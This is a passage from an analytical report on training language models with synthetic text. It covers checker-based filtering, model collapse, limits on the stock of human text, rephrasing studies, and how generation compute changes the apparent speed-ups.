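The checker didn't have to be perfect. When Feng and colleagues made it accept a little over half of the wrong answers, the new model still outperformed the generator, although only about a third of the retained answers were correct (own calculation). In their theory for two-way classification, unlimited synthetic data gives a perfect classifier if correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the retained examples, and a completely wrong one if they don't. The eigenvalue task tolerated a larger share of wrong answers, perhaps because wrong answers that differ from one another do less harm than wrong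 answers that agree.

Their second experiment was closer to ordinary language. They took 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on an eighth of them, and had it summarise all the articles. They scored each generated summary with Rouge-1, which counts the words shared with the human-written summary. Training on the best-scoring eighth of the generated summaries gave a better model than training on all the human ones.

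The result shows that selecting from synthetic text can produce better training examples than the human originals, at least by this measure. But the checker needed a human summary of every article to choose that eighth, so the result doesn't show that a developer could have done without those summaries.

Choosing a good checker was harder without access to those summaries. Feng and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama-3 select the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama-2, but its selections worked about as well as random ones. Llama-2 did better when selecting from its own output, so the stronger writer is evidently not always the better judge of another model's work. Training on Llama-2's selections produced a model that beat the generator. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 selected examples that were easy to learn,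 and note that it had many more articles to choose from than it had originally trained on.

Developers already use checked model output where correctness is easy to test. Feng and colleagues cite Haluptzok and colleagues (2022), who had a model write programs and filtered out the incorrect ones, and Trinh and colleagues (2024), who used a symbolic deduction engine to verify solutions to Olympiad geometry problems. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of filtering as a core part of modern pipelines, such as the one for the code-writing model DeepSeek-Coder.

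Yi and colleagues also study repeated cycles of generating, checking and retraining. In their regression model, the checker has its own estimate of the true weights and rejects examples too far from it. One round can reduce the error because the filter removes some of the generator's random mistakes. Over many rounds, with growing samples, the model converges on the checker's estimate. Stricter filtering speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the result. If the checker's estimate is slightly wrong, the model may improve at first and then get worse.

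In an image experiment in the same paper, Yi and colleagues trained a generator on only 500 handwritten digits. They then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output rated most realistic by a checker that had been trained on 60,000 real images. The generator's Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better, reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on those 60,000 images. The improvement still depended on real data, which influenced the generator through the checker's selections.

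The final images were still less varied than they should have been. Yi and colleagues attribute this partly to the small starting set and partly to the checker, which was more likely to reject the kinds of digit the generator drew poorly. A filter meant to raise quality can therefore cut off the tails of the distribution, much as beam search does.

This is a serious problem for open-ended prose, which has no equivalent of an answer key or a program's tests. An essay can be accurate but dull, or unusual in a way that a scoring model wrongly rates as poor writing. Yi and colleagues call any single numerical score for open-ended text inherently subjective. They also cite a result by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) that repeated selection by a reward score drives a model towards only the highest-scoring outputs and reduces diversity. If the scoring model gives higher scores to conventional prose,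 each round of selection will make the training text more conventional while its scores rise.

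## Synthetic text as a substitute for human text and for compute

Having a model rewrite human documents avoids part of this problem, because the content still comes from a person. Researchers call this rephrasing, and much of the recent work on pretraining with synthetic data relies on it. They claim that rephrased text can extend a limited stock of human text and that it can bring a model to a given loss with less compute. A method can do one without the other. For example, generating dozens of paraphrases of every document might get more out of a small archive but use more compute than training the model.

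### The stock of human text

The best-known estimate of the stock of public human text comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They estimated about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repeated use, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032.

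*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. Under the usual scaling laws, the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute requires twice the data. If data use doubled every year from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 in 2024, it would reach 300 trillion in 2028. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last less than two years longer (own calculations).

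### Faster training with rephrased text

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, each with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion training tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated the synthetic text by rewriting Common Crawl pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from keywords, so their content came from the model itself.

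Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own gave no speed-up. Textbook-style text on its own gave notably higher loss, and a mixture with two thirds textbook-style text was still worse than web text alone. A mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

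It is unclear how much of the speed-up Kang and colleagues measured directly. They fitted curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and checked them against runs of 200 billion, with an average error of 0.41%. They then extrapolated to 8 trillion. They report the 5-to-10-fold range for "larger data budgets" but do not say in the main text whether it comes from the runs or the extrapolation. A tenfold gain within the measured range would require the mixture to reach, with 20 billion tokens, the loss that web text reached with 200 billion.

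Kang and colleagues put the best share of rephrased text at about 30%, but that figure is less precise than it sounds. Their finer search tested no shares between 20% and 50%, so the estimate presumably relies on interpolation or on the main runs at 33%.

The comparison also favoured rephrasing because the web text was unfiltered. Rewriting a messy page as clean prose partly substitutes for a quality filter, which developers normally apply anyway. The test sets also came from other collections, so the web text didn't match them either. This mismatch probably helps explain why the fitted curves give the rephrased mixtures a lower floor than web text alone, and it is why the result doesn't contradict *Strong Model Collapse*.

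Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 models of different sizes as generators of synthetic training text. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one, and did worse at Wikipedia-style rewriting. They tested this only by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens, of which up to 20% were synthetic.

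All of these experiments cover a single generation, so they show that one round of rephrasing can help, but not what happens when the resulting model rephrases the training data for the next model.

### What the generated text costs

The speed-up is based only on the compute for training the target model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and generation takes about 2. For a 1-billion-parameter model that gets a third of its text from a 7-billion-parameter generator, generation adds about 4.7 billion FLOP per training token to the 6 billion for training. Including generation reduces a speed-up of 5 to 10 times to about 2.8 to 5.6 times.

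The generator also has to read each source document, at about another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the rewrite is as long as its source, this doubles the cost of generation. In general, for a target with N parameters, a generator with G parameters and a synthetic share R, the cost of reading and writing relative to training is

4GR / 6N = (2/3) × R × G/N.

The table applies this to a synthetic share of one third and, for comparison, assumes the same original speed-up in every case (own estimates).

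| Target and generator | Generation cost as a share of training cost | What a 5–10× gain becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1B target, 7B generator, writing only | 78% | 2.8–5.6× |
| The same, with reading | 156% | 2.0–3.9× |
| The same, with the rewrites shared by four such models | 39% | 3.6–7.2× |
| 70B target, 7B generator | 2% | 4.9–9.8× |
| 1B target, 70B generator | 1,556% | 0.3–0.6× |

Reusing the rewritten text helps because the developer generates it only once. A larger target model helps because training takes more compute while generating each rewritten token takes the same amount. But the speed-up may shrink for larger models. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated to larger models at a fixed 50 billion tokens, synthetic data looked less favourable than when they extrapolated to more data.

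FLOP counts can also understate the hardware time needed to generate text, because models write one token at a time and may leave much of the hardware idle unless they handle many documents at once. Training the generator takes compute too. A developer who downloads a free model can ignore that compute because someone else has already done the training, but a developer who has to train the generator first must count it.

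### Scaling laws that include the cost

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include the compute used to read and rewrite text in the total budget. Besides the usual terms for model size and data, their scaling law has a loss floor that depends on the share of rewritten text and a penalty for repeating human text. They choose the model size, number of tokens and share of rewrites that give the lowest predicted loss for a fixed compute budget.

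In the compute-limited setting, human text is plentiful and comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. The rewrites come from FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token data set that *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduced. SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrote each page as a maths exposition, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial.

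The best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22, as rewriting took less compute relative to training. To test the forecast, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 33 times as much compute as any run used in the fit. Its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction and lower than that of otherwise identical models with 0%, 50% or 100% rewrites. For a model of this size, rewriting added less than 2% to the compute used for training (own calculation).

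They measured loss in bits per byte, for which lower is better, on Paloma, a set of 16 text sources. The model trained with rewrites averaged 0.983, compared with 1.061 for the model trained without them and 0.972 for SmolLM2, which produced the rewrites. The model trained with rewrites beat SmolLM2 on ten of the 16 sources, though not on average. The rewrites explain only part of that result, because the model trained without them also beat SmolLM2 on six sources.

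The improvement over human text alone was also uneven. One source, a collection of programming languages, accounted for a third of it (own calculation), while there was essentially no improvement on ordinary web text from the C4 collection. SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code and mathematics that FineWeb-Edu lacks, and the new model evidently learned some of it from the rewrites. On separate maths and code tests, training entirely on rewrites eventually gave the lowest loss.

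The new model thus benefited from human text that wasn't in its own training set and from someone else's compute. SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, 11 times the new model's budget. A developer who had to pay to train both models would probably have done better to train directly on the code.

### When human text runs short

The data-limited setting removes most of this outside help. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and trained target models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each target, they pretrained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over the same 5 billion tokens. They then taught it to rewrite with 1,000 documents that a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, had rewritten.

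Models trained only on repeated human text began to overfit once the budget exceeded three passes, so their loss on new text rose while they kept learning the training text. At every model size, the best mixture with rewrites reached a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at a budget of three passes to 71% at 24. The target models also beat their rewriters, but the rewriters were easy to beat because each had seen the data only once.

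The rewriter could add very little outside information, so most of the benefit probably came from extra computation on the same text. The information argument doesn't rule this out for real models. The benefit depended on the task. On question answering, human text alone was better for budgets of up to six passes. The budgets leave out the rewriter's pretraining, which would add about a third to the smallest budget but only 4% to the largest (own calculation).

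#### Repeating data with stronger regularisation

A developer can also repeat the human text and try to prevent overfitting directly. Kim and colleagues did this in 2025 with 200 million tokens of web text, using stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise individual documents. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one.

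With this change, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the ordinary recipe would have done with 2.09 times as much data. Averaging the predictions of five such models raised the factor to 3.75. The same paper's figures of 2.29 and 5.17 are extrapolations, the first to a single infinitely large model and the second to infinitely many of them. None of these gains required synthetic text.

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original text. The new model clearly outperformed its teacher. They attribute this to an effect similar to averaging two separately trained models. The experiment again covered one generation and retained all the human text.

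Rephrasing still helps against this stronger baseline, though the gain looks smaller. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used the same 200 million tokens, a well-regularised 300-million-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter generator in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. With 32 rephrased versions of each document, loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. Adding more versions seemed to help little.

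They gained more by having the generator write explanations of how each part of a document led to the next. Inserting 32 such explanations turned each document into one long "megadocument" and raised the factor to 1.80. This saves data but takes considerable compute. Writing the 32 rephrased versions alone took about two and a half times as much compute as training the model (own estimate).

Other methods can improve on repetition without a generator. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

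#### SynPro

The largest gains in unique data come from SynPro, which Yu and Xiong (2026) describe in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They trained models of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, mostly with a tenth of the human text that is optimal under the usual scaling laws. Whenever a model stopped improving, they used reinforcement learning to update the generator and had it write new versions of the same documents. They rewarded the generator for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source and producing text the current model could still learn from. They kept the earlier text and added the new text to it.

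Yu and Xiong measured the benefit in effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would give the same benchmark accuracy in a single pass. With a tenth of the recommended data, SynPro yielded 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition for the smallest model, 3.7 times for the middle one and 3.4 times for the largest. With 15% of the recommended data, the factor for the smallest model was 8.6. A generator built from the 400-million-parameter model itself still reached a factor of 4.8, so the generator didn't have to be a stronger outside model, although outside models still scored its output.

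These factors aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues. Yu and Xiong don't list weight decay among their training settings, and part of SynPro's advantage might disappear against repetition with strong regularisation. They also measure accuracy on mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, which may favour SynPro because it turns many documents into questions and answers. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro beat fresh human text on average but was clearly worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation. SynPro also had lower loss than repetition on three held-out collections, so the gain isn't only due to format.

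The faithfulness reward also seems to matter for the tails. The generator drifted away from its sources without the reward. Adding it brought the spread of perplexities in the rewritten text much closer to that of human text, though it was still somewhat narrower.

#### Larger models

Paraphrasing human text may stop helping as models grow. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared repetition with paraphrasing for models of 14 to 600 million parameters, without counting the compute used to generate the paraphrases. Their fitted law implies that, at 20 tokens of human text per parameter, a 600-million-parameter model can gain as much from repetition as from fresh text about four times the size of the original corpus, but only about 0.7 times from paraphrasing (own calculation). Extrapolating beyond the models they tested, they predict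 that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above.

Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this prediction. Their result does show that rewrites can help a model of that size, but the two experiments tested different things. Qin and colleagues used paraphrases to extend their training corpus and tested on held-out text from the same corpus. Roberts and colleagues had plenty of human text in this setting, and much of their gain came from kinds of text that this data covered poorly. Their result on C4, where rewriting made almost no difference, is compatible with the pessimistic prediction.

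### Compute-equivalent gain

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement. For the 1-billion-parameter model in the worked example, Kang and colleagues' speed-up gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.0 to 3.9 after counting the compute used for reading and writing. This gain is substantial, but it assumes that the 5-to-10-fold range holds for this model and that the alternative is unfiltered web text.

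The answer can be very different when the aim is to save data, as SynPro's compute use shows. Yu and Xiong report the GPU-hours in the SynPro column. The columns for the alternatives are this report's own estimates, calculated from those GPU-hours.

| Model and available human text | Repetition until it stops helping | SynPro | Fresh human text, for SynPro's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M, 0.8 billion tokens | 37 | 221 | 115 |
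| 1.1B, 2.2 billion tokens | 343 | 614 | 501 |

Compared with fresh text, SynPro has a compute-equivalent gain of only about 0.5 for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one, so a developer who had the extra human text would save compute by using it. For a developer without it, the alternative is to repeat the existing text, but repetition has already stopped helping and no number of further passes would reach SynPro's accuracy. SynPro's compute-equivalent gain over repetition therefore has no finite value. Better regularisation could change this by making further passes useful.

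A single figure for the benefit of synthetic data can't carry over to frontier models, because the benefit depends on the quality of the human text, among other things. Roberts and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered web collection. The architecture may matter too. Most of these experiments use dense models, which use every parameter for every token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit to repeated data more than dense models do.

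The biggest difference is probably the model that generates the synthetic text. A small laboratory can use synthetic text to transfer knowledge from a model that cost far more to train than its own. A frontier developer has no such model and must rely on its earlier models, which learned from much the same text. The data-limited experiments of Roberts and colleagues come closest to the frontier developer's situation, but they stop at 3 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens of human text.
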